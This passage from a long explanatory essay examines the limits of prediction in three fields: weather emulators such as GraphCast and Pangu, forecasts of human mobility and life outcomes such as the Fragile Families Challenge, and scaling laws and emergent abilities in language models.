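The networks with complete data behaved more like the real system but predicted it less accurately. Extra information would not hurt an ideal forecaster, which could ignore it, but these networks make small errors at every step. If a network also tracks the fast variables, those errors grow as fast as they would in the real system and spread to the slow variables. A network given only the slow variables has no fast variables in which errors can grow, and it learns the average effect of the fast ones. The friction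 coefficient of a sphere in water similarly represents the average effect of the water molecules.

Physics-based models have to use approximate formulas for the average effect of motions too small for their grid to resolve, and these formulas are a major source of error. A finer grid reduces the need for them, so it usually improves the model, but the gain for large-scale forecasts shrinks as the grid gets finer.

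Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested the idea on the published Pangu networks, running each one continuously at its own time step. The 24-hour network made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, at a rate closer to ICON's.

The number of steps could also explain this result. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach the end of the second day, while the 24-hour network takes two, and each step adds some error. The 1-hour network also produces unrealistic small-scale patterns, and its fastest error growth is not always where it rains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this network reproduces the real butterfly effect. Their Lorenz 96 experiments are stronger evidence, because they varied the information and the number of steps separately. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their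 slow error growth, even with the shortest step.

Other work also suggests that emulators simplify the atmosphere. Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, estimated the local dimension of sea-level pressure maps, which is roughly the number of independent ways the weather can vary around its current state. The emulators' forecasts systematically had a lower dimension than the real maps.

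### Emulators that include chance

The equation for a sphere in water includes a random force as well as friction, but many weather emulators have no random component, so they give a single forecast for each starting state. Probabilistic emulators use random numbers to produce an ensemble of forecasts, whose spread should show how uncertain the weather is.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) tested four of these emulators: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. It compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. In all four, the largest differences between forecasts moved to longer wavelengths over time, as expected from Lorenz's 1969 argument. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the emulators have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth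 of small-scale differences.

The evidence for this second conclusion is thin. At a wavelength of about 400 km, three of the emulators started with differences already as large as they could get, so no growth was possible. Only NeuralGCM started well below that level, and its differences at first shrank when they should have grown quickly. It also had the coarsest grid of the four, with a spacing close to the smallest scale in question. All the forecasts began on a single day, 26 June 2021. The differences came from the emulators' own random numbers, so the test did not repeat Selz and Craig's experiment with tiny errors.

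Chen and colleagues also examined how energy moves between scales. The three emulators without a physics-based core had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but they did not reproduce its transfer from small scales to larger ones. NeuralGCM reproduced this transfer more closely but had too little energy at small scales. Skill scores based on average error do not reveal either problem.

### Starting states found with hindsight

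Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. A program can calculate how a small change to each number in GraphCast's starting state would affect the error of a later forecast. They ran a two-day forecast from an ERA5 state, compared it with what had happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. After up to 100 rounds of adjustment, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the adjusted state. Each search could change about ten million numbers in the starting state.

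They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, with forecasts of up to 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86% lower than for forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and in the worst case it was 77% lower. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued the search to 32 days. The average anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was statistically detectable until day 33.

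The search used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict, and day 33 is only one day after the end of the period it used. Vonich and Hakim describe their result as proof that such starting states exist, and say that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time.

A model may have a starting state from which it would track a system closely, even if nobody can predict that system. If a random kick of up to 0.001 is added to each step of the doubling map, nobody can forecast the result far ahead, even from an exact starting point. But there is always another starting point from which the ordinary map, without kicks, stays within 0.001 of the kicked path forever (if 0 and 1 count as the same point). The later digits of that starting point already include the effect of the kicks, so it can be calculated only after the whole path is known.

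Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month, and that fast-growing small errors affect it only weakly. If so, the emulators' lack of a butterfly effect might not be much of a defect.

GraphCast's slow error growth offers another explanation. In a test with nearly identical starting states, its errors doubled about once a day, without the rapid early growth seen in detailed physics-based models. At that rate, a difference grows about a billionfold in 30 days, so a search can steer the day-30 forecast by changing roughly the ninth decimal digit of the starting state. The need for such fine changes fits Vonich and Hakim's report that ordinary arithmetic, with about seven digits, gave diminishing returns beyond 14 days. If errors grew as they do in ICON, steering the forecast a month ahead would require many more digits.

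Slow growth probably explains much of why the search could reach so far, but a search can succeed only if the emulator has some path that stays close to the real weather. GraphCast evidently has such paths for a month at a time, which is good evidence that it represents large-scale weather well.

Some of the adjustments also correct errors in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies indicate that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment alone to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2%.

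Vonich and Hakim tried the adjusted states in Pangu to see how much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. At day four, where Pangu benefited most, the average error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. An earlier study of a single event, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, had found similar gains in both emulators. Pangu can use only one of GraphCast's two starting states and lacks some of its variables, so the 21% may understate how much of the adjustment was a genuine correction. However, neither emulator reproduces the butterfly effect, so a better test would be to use the adjusted states in a physics-based model that resolves storms.

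### Weather without precedent

Emulators are less reliable when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than emulators. A physics-based model can calculate the effects of an unusually warm sea or moist air mass from the same equations it uses on ordinary days, while an emulator has to extend a fitted rule to conditions in which nobody has checked it.

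Emulators can sometimes forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place by learning from similar weather in other regions. Researchers have studied this ability using Dubai's record rainfall of 2024. Learning from other regions does not help with a storm stronger than any in the global record. An emulator can forecast such storms poorly and still have a high average score, because very rare events contribute little to the average.

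Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether coarse-graining is part of the reason for these failures, but their experiments do not show whether it is. They also suggest that backcasts, in which an emulator starts from an extreme event and works backwards, might help researchers find the conditions that lead to rare extremes. Nobody has yet shown that this gives reliable results.

### Climate as a forecast of statistics

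Climate is the statistics of weather, such as the average July temperature in Berlin or the share of days with heavy rain. A forecaster can predict these statistics far beyond the two-week limit, when the starting state no longer matters, just as one can predict the histogram of the doubling map without knowing any of its individual values. If sunlight, greenhouse gases and other outside influences stayed the same, a long enough weather record would be an adequate model of the climate.

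When those influences change, the old statistics may no longer hold. For example, when the multiplier in its formula is 4, the logistic map often visits the lowest tenth of its range. If the multiplier drops to 3.8, the map soon leaves that tenth and never returns. Someone could work this out in advance from the formula, but not from a histogram of values recorded before the change.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that climate emulators trained on coarse-grained output from detailed physics-based simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main climate statistics. But they cite idealised experiments in which models trained without some of the state variables failed to reproduce the response to an outside change. They think coarse-graining helps in forecasting large-scale weather days ahead but probably does the most harm in long-term climate emulation, where training data are often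 averaged over about 100 km and sometimes over a whole day.

An emulator trained only on the past 40 years has no data on the carbon dioxide levels of a much warmer world. Physics-based simulations of such a world can supply that data, but the emulator then learns any errors in them. The simulations rely on approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, and forty years of accurate weather forecasts cannot confirm that these formulas will still hold when the climate changes.

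## People's movements and life outcomes: large data sets and small regressions

To predict where a person will go next, or how well a nine-year-old will do at school at fifteen, forecasters have to fit models to records of many people's lives. Unlike weather forecasters, who can use the equations of physics, they have no equations to rely on when past data run out. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues estimated from phone records that even an ideal method could predict a person's next location correctly at most about 93% of the time. In a competition whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of American families, and the best did only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

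### From entropy to a limit on accuracy

Song and colleagues studied 45,000 phone users. The phone company's records gave the tower that handled each call, so a "location" was the area around a tower. Suppose a forecaster knows everywhere a person has been, and there are C places where the person could be next. The best guess is the most likely place, which has probability p. For a given p, the next location is most uncertain if the other C − 1 places are equally likely. Its entropy S therefore satisfies

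S ≤ H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(C − 1),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is Fano's inequality. Once p is above 1/C, the right side shrinks as p grows, so a person whose next location has high entropy cannot also have a high p. Xu and colleagues show that the inequality also holds on average over all pasts, with the entropy rate in place of S and the accuracy of an ideal forecaster in place of p.

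For example, suppose the entropy rate is 0.8 bits and there are 50 places, so log₂ 49 is 5.61. If p were 0.9, the right side would be 0.47 + 0.56 = 1.03 bits, which is more than 0.8, so p could be higher. If p were 0.95, the right side would be 0.57 bits, which is less than 0.8, so p can't be that high. The two sides are equal at p = 0.926, so no method could be right more than 92.6% of the time.

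The true limit may be much lower. If the 0.8 bits always reflected a choice between two places, the best guess would be right only 76% of the time. Song and colleagues set C to the number of different places in a person's record, but nobody can reach all of those places in one step. Smith and colleagues proposed counting only the places the person had moved to directly from any one location. If that number is 10 instead of 50, the limit in the example falls to 89.8%. Xu and colleagues reported that this correction lowered the estimated limit by more than 30% in some cases, with the largest effects for small areas and short time steps.

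The entropy rate also has to come from the record. Song and colleagues used a method related to file compression. For each position i in a record of t locations, they found the length Λᵢ of the shortest sequence starting there that had not appeared earlier. These lengths are long if the person keeps repeating the same movements. The estimate is

S ≈ t log₂ t / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₜ).

In a record of 1,000 locations, an average length of 12.5 gives an entropy of 0.8 bits. Xu and colleagues print the formula with a natural logarithm, which gives the same entropy as 0.55 nats. Treating 0.55 as a value in bits in Fano's inequality would give a limit on predictability of 95%.

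*Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly. The estimate is usually too high for short records or people who visit many places, which makes the predictability limit too low. Gaps in the data have a similar effect, and most of the 45,000 users had no recorded location for up to 80% of the time because they made no calls. The published limit can therefore be wrong in either direction.

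*On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) objects that the method assumes a Markov process and so ignores long-term correlations. Fano's inequality does not need that assumption, because p and S can depend on the whole past. The objection applies better to the entropy estimate, since a short record can miss habits that take months to show.

### What the 93% measures

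The limit also depends on how finely the record divides space and time. Using detailed GPS tracks, Lin and colleagues found that larger map cells raised the limit from about 90% to 93%, and that longer gaps between readings lowered it.

*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that the high limits on predictability mostly reflect people staying where they are. If someone moves five times a day, their location matches the previous reading 98% of the time when readings are five minutes apart, and 79% when they are an hour apart. A forecaster who always predicts "no change" will therefore score well without knowing anything about where the person goes.

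The limit on predictability is lower when records leave out the time spent in one place. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) applied the same method to Gowalla, a service where people reported the places they visited, and found limits clustered around 40%. Xu and colleagues describe a similar comparison for web browsing, in which the limit was 80–90% when researchers recorded the main website in each time window and 60–80% when they kept only the order of the visits.

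A very short model can predict most of what is predictable in phone data. Lu and colleagues tested several on 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Predictions based on how often a person visited each place were right about 80% of the time. A first-order Markov chain, which uses only the present location and the person's usual moves from it, was right more than 90% of the time, and including earlier locations added little. How close this is to the limit, the highest accuracy any method could reach, is less clear. Xu and colleagues put the limit for most of these users at 85–90%, below the accuracy they report, but also say that the chain reached about 93% of the limit. Either the figures cover different users or days, or the estimated limit is too low.

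The chain also cannot predict a visit to a place where the person has never been, and Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of trips were to such places. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare but important moves. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the population of Port-au-Prince fell by 23% within 19 days, yet the estimated limit on how accurately people's daily locations could be predicted stayed at about 80%. Many people went where they had spent Christmas, so their earlier movements would have helped a forecaster guess their destinations after the earthquake, but could not have shown beforehand that they were about to leave.

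### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predictions about people's lives often concern changes such as an eviction or the loss of a job. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to find out how well researchers could predict them. The challenge used a study of about 4,900 children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried mothers. Interviewers had collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, which gave 12,942 variables for each family.

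The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training. They received the outcomes for 2,121 families and submitted predictions for others whose outcomes the organisers had kept back. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

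A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who gives every family the average of the training data scores 0.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best R² for grades was 0.19. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone.

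In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the organisers' benchmark was a regression on the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, were only slightly better. The error depended strongly on the family, so different methods tended to fail on the same families.

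A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes that differ in frequency. Eviction was rare in the training data, affecting only 6% of families. Suppose a model correctly divides families into two equal groups, one with a 10% risk of eviction and one with a 2% risk. Its R² is only 0.03, but a charity that offered help to the first group would reach five-sixths of the families who would otherwise be evicted. A court would learn very little from the model about whether a particular family would be evicted.

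### Accuracy and skill

Six outcomes are too few to show whether life outcomes in general are hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best using some families and tested it on others. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

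They also compared each model with a regression on a single variable, which a program had picked automatically. The median gain in R² over this regression was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. Meteorologists call the gain over a simple reference forecast "skill".

A short model can therefore match every longer one and still predict badly. It can also predict well, as it did for the child's height at 15, where a regression on the child's sex and height at age 9 had an R² of 0.62, the same as the best of the thousands of models. For most of the other outcomes, both the short model and the long ones predicted poorly. Comparing models shows which one to use, but judging whether it is adequate requires looking at the size of its remaining error.

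Outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict than those that concerned only the child, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. Scales that combine several answers, such as a material hardship scale that averages 11 questions, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers, so a coarser outcome can be easier to predict. These results are provisional, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half.

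### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts. If X stands for the variables, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²].

The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with identical values for every variable. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method can remove it without changing the task, for example by adding variables. The second term, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such people. It arises because the forecaster must estimate that average from limited data.

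The researchers interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out what lay behind the errors. They chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best Challenge model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. Another child's father had died after the age-9 survey, so the survey could not have recorded his death or Charles's term in the basement.

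Other causes already existed at age 9, but the survey had missed them or measured them too coarsely. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and the girl's grades were well above the prediction. Another girl's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The girl said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but children with much milder problems could give the same answer.

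These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them after the event. To know whether a helpful neighbour would improve predictions, researchers would have to check how other children with such neighbours did at school. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

Adding many variables increases learning error unless the number of families grows too. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and a model included only their separate effects and the interactions between pairs, it would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families. A forecaster who instead looked for families identical in every respect would be unlikely to find any, just as a weather forecaster is unlikely to find a past day that matches today exactly.

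### Predicting births in the Netherlands

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe a recent competition with far more data in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. They asked 147 researchers to use data from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18–45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers of the whole population, which included income, education, housing and family ties, and could train their models on about 4 million people. The other data set was a survey that had outcomes for only 987 people in its training data, but it included questions about whether and when they intended to have children.

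The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) and recall (the share of actual new parents whom the model identified). The best survey model had 91% precision and 66% recall, while the best register model had 55% precision and 64% recall.

| Data | F1 of a short model | Best F1 | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.64 (stated intentions only) | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |
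| Registers | 0.19 (age, sex, children, partner, education) | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |

With the survey data, a model using one question about intentions beat 62% of the submitted models. The best score may be slightly too high, because the organisers scored 69 submissions on the same 395 people. With the register data, the longer models did much better than the short one, but the table overstates the difference. The short model predicted a birth only if its probability was above one half, which is rare for an event that happens to 15% of people. Several teams instead chose the threshold that gave them the best F1.

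On the register data, the newest methods scored slightly below a conventional method that combines many decision trees. A transformer trained on sequences of life events and a large language model trained on written descriptions of people's lives both scored 0.57.

The ceiling comes from a simulation of chance in human reproduction. Sivak and colleagues created artificial people with the ages, partners and intentions of real survey respondents. Each month, those who wanted a child and had a partner conceived with a probability that depended on their age and a randomly assigned fertility. Some pregnancies ended in miscarriage, and a few people had a child because contraception failed. The researchers then fitted a regression using age, partnership and intentions. Only these three factors and chance affected the simulated births, so all of the regression's errors were due to chance.

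The ceiling is a range because of uncertainty about contraceptive failure, which caused between 1% and 17% of births in the simulation. The ceiling could be too low, since medical tests might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random. It could also be too high, because the simulated people never changed their minds, separated or lost a job. Better predictions could therefore probably close only part of the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling.

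### Missing variables, too few cases or chance

Predictions may be poor because the data lack important variables, because the data cover too few people, or because the outcome depends heavily on chance. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies.

If the main problem is too few cases, adding people while keeping the same variables should improve the predictions. In the Dutch registers, increasing the training set from the size of the survey to 4 million people raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.59, and most of the gain came from the first 100,000. The register model had about 4,000 times as many training cases as the survey model, but a larger squared error on the people in the survey's test set. Adding more people would therefore probably not improve birth predictions much with these methods, although a more flexible method might make better use of them.

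The American study is much smaller, and its shortage of cases clearly does some harm. For 31% of the outcomes in the study by Cantrell and colleagues, the selected model did worse than the one-variable regression, even though that regression was among the candidates. With more families, the selection would have been more reliable. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, propose another remedy, starting from a language model that has already learned about human lives from text. The language model in the Dutch competition is a weak test of this idea, because general knowledge should matter less when there are 4 million examples to learn from.

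Researchers can test for missing variables by adding information about the same people. Removing the questions about intentions made the Dutch survey models much worse, and no combination of the other variables made up for the loss. Adding the register model's predictions to a survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) found useful information in essays written by people born in Britain in 1958, a source that standard surveys leave out. These results show that better variables can help, but not that they would make individual predictions accurate.

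Chance is the hardest explanation to test, because an unmeasured variable could always account for the remaining error. Researchers could shorten the forecast, for example by predicting grades at 15 from data collected at 14 instead of 9. If the error fell sharply, much of the original error must have come from events or changes between those ages. In a forecast made when a child is 9, a father's later death has the same effect as chance unless there were already signs of it. The best evidence for chance comes from a mechanism that researchers understand independently of the predictions, as they partly do for conception, but nobody has a comparable model of how chance affects grades or evictions.

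It is easier to predict what share of a large group will have a child than which of them will, just as it is easier to predict the share of heads in many coin tosses than the result of each toss. But the share can change from one period to the next, because a recession or a new policy can change many people's plans at once.

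## Language models in training: smooth loss, uncertain abilities

The average error of a large language model is much easier to forecast than the tasks it will be able to do. Developers want both forecasts because they can usually afford only one large training run. They therefore train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and extrapolate to the large one.

### The scaling law

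The error they forecast is the loss, the average code length per token. Researchers usually give it in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They described the final losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

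N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters on the right are constants fitted to the runs. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. This kind of formula, called a scaling law, summarises hundreds of training runs in five numbers but doesn't describe what the networks learned.

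Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of these runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues' largest test of their findings was Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, N^0.3478 is about 5,915 and D^0.3658 is about 27,740, so the predicted loss is

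1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats.

A network with this loss is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between parameters and training tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when α times the second term equals β times the third. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028. An earlier network, Gopher, used about as much computation but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its products are 0.018 and 0.048, so it was too large for its data, and its predicted loss is 2.000. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about Gopher from their own fits. They trained Chinchilla to test it, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

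Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times as much data would take a hundred times the computation but, by the formula, would reduce the loss by only 4.5%, to 1.886.

### Forecasts beyond the data

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report says that OpenAI fitted a curve with a constant floor to the final losses of networks trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate. This was a genuine forecast over a very long range, but only a single case, and OpenAI chose which result to publish.

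At that range, predictions depend heavily on whether the formula includes a floor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a pure power law, in which the loss falls toward zero as the 0.052 power of computation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 21%. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.974, this would give 1.57, well below Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor. A pure power law may therefore fit a limited range of runs but fail badly outside it.

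The same formula can give different forecasts if its constants differ. The table compares Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants with those from the later fit.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |

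The two fits agree almost exactly for a small network and separate as the network grows, because the loss in the original fit has a lower floor and declines more slowly. The original constants were wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers caused their fitting program to stop too early. Their fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, but they trained Chinchilla with 20, which is about the ratio the refitted constants give.

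The same mistake made the original fit look much more precise than it was. The ratio a = β/(α + β) determines how fast the best network size grows with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it a range of 0.454 to 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis from the published chart and found a range more than forty times wider. Its central estimate was about 0.50, which supports the original advice to increase parameters and data at the same rate.

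Some uncertainty remains even when the fitting is done correctly. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a method that finds the best constants to within a guaranteed margin. It divides the possible values of the five constants into boxes. After a change of variables, increasing any constant never lowers the predicted losses, so the corners where all the constants are lowest and highest give limits on every prediction inside the box. If even the best match within these limits is worse than a fit already found, the method discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half.

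They applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. Among these fits, the highest and lowest estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, since the standard method's errors were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the smallest possible error still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

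These factors are so large because the loss curve is nearly flat close to its floor. In the table, the refitted constants predict a loss of 1.886 at a hundred times Chinchilla's computation. The original constants predict the same loss at only about three times Chinchilla's computation, although the two forecasts for the larger network differ by 0.08 nats. So the same formula can be adequate for predicting the loss of a network of a given size but useless for predicting how much computation a given loss requires.

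The form of the law seems to apply more widely than its constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to diffusion models, which generate text by a different method, and found similar exponents. But the best training for these models used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla recipe, with a correspondingly smaller network.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

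*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough, alone, to predict such abilities. Commonly cited cases include multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. This definition differs from weak emergence, which concerns whether a result can be derived without simulating the system. An ability could appear suddenly when performance is plotted against model size and still be easy to predict with a better method.

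In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the test. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates the argument with the function x^n, which stays near zero over much of its range and then rises steeply. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. The probability of a correct answer is then the tenth power of the accuracy per token:

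| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions if only whole answers counted, the same as a model that had learned nothing. Its test scores would not show the steady improvement in its accuracy per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces charts by Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent jumps disappear when a smooth metric replaces an all-or-nothing one.

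If every jump occurred only because a ten-token answer must be entirely correct to score, forecasters could extrapolate the accuracy per token and raise it to the tenth power. But small errors in the accuracy would become large errors in the score. An accuracy of 0.90, give or take 0.02, corresponds to a score between 0.28 and 0.43. The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, and they may not be. A model that gets every token right on 90% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest also has an accuracy of 0.90 per token, but it scores 0.90 instead of 0.35.

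*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a yes-or-no metric but improves steadily on a finer one. The right metric for a forecaster depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants a working computer program can't use one with only 90% of its tokens right, so the forecaster needs to predict whether the whole answer is correct. The finer metric can still help with that prediction.

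A smooth metric can also improve when a model's ability does not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options and the correct one is equally likely to be in any position. A model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

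This objection shows that smooth curves are not always evidence of gradual learning, but it doesn't show that the learning is sudden. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) replies more directly to Schaeffer and colleagues with a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. For that task, the jump is in what the network can compute. However, a minimum size for one specially designed task does not explain the jumps that researchers see on ordinary tests, which may happen at much larger sizes.

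### How often test scores follow a simple curve

Many researchers first predict a model's loss and then convert it to a test score, rather than predicting the score directly from the model's size. Two models with the same loss often do about equally well on a test, even if one is larger and the other was trained for longer. In the simplest cases, the score is a linear function of the exponential of the loss.

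In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores closely followed a predictable line as the loss fell on only 18 of the tests (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or varied too much to show a clear one.

Which training dataset appears better can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of text, using a test of conversational question answering. The models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code.

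Small differences in the experiment can also change the shape of the curve. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean line in one project and a curve that changed direction in another, which used fewer answer choices. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one project because the models' losses were too similar, but showed one in the other, where the losses covered a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tests might therefore look regular with more or larger models. The 39% figure describes one set of experiments and is not a general limit on prediction.

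*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the relationship between loss and ability held across changes in model size, architecture and the way the text was divided into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same. The data plausibly matters because a model can reach the same average loss by being good at code and poor at stories or the reverse. Developers often change their data between models, so a forecast based on old data may fail. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that receives more information about each training run, but still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge.

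### Abilities that depend on the random seed

Most charts of ability against size include only one model of each size, but a model's ability also depends on its random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

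As the models got larger, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of successful models rose gradually. Suppose the share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success 54% of the time, and at least one larger model doing worse than a smaller one 39% of the time. This could explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found.

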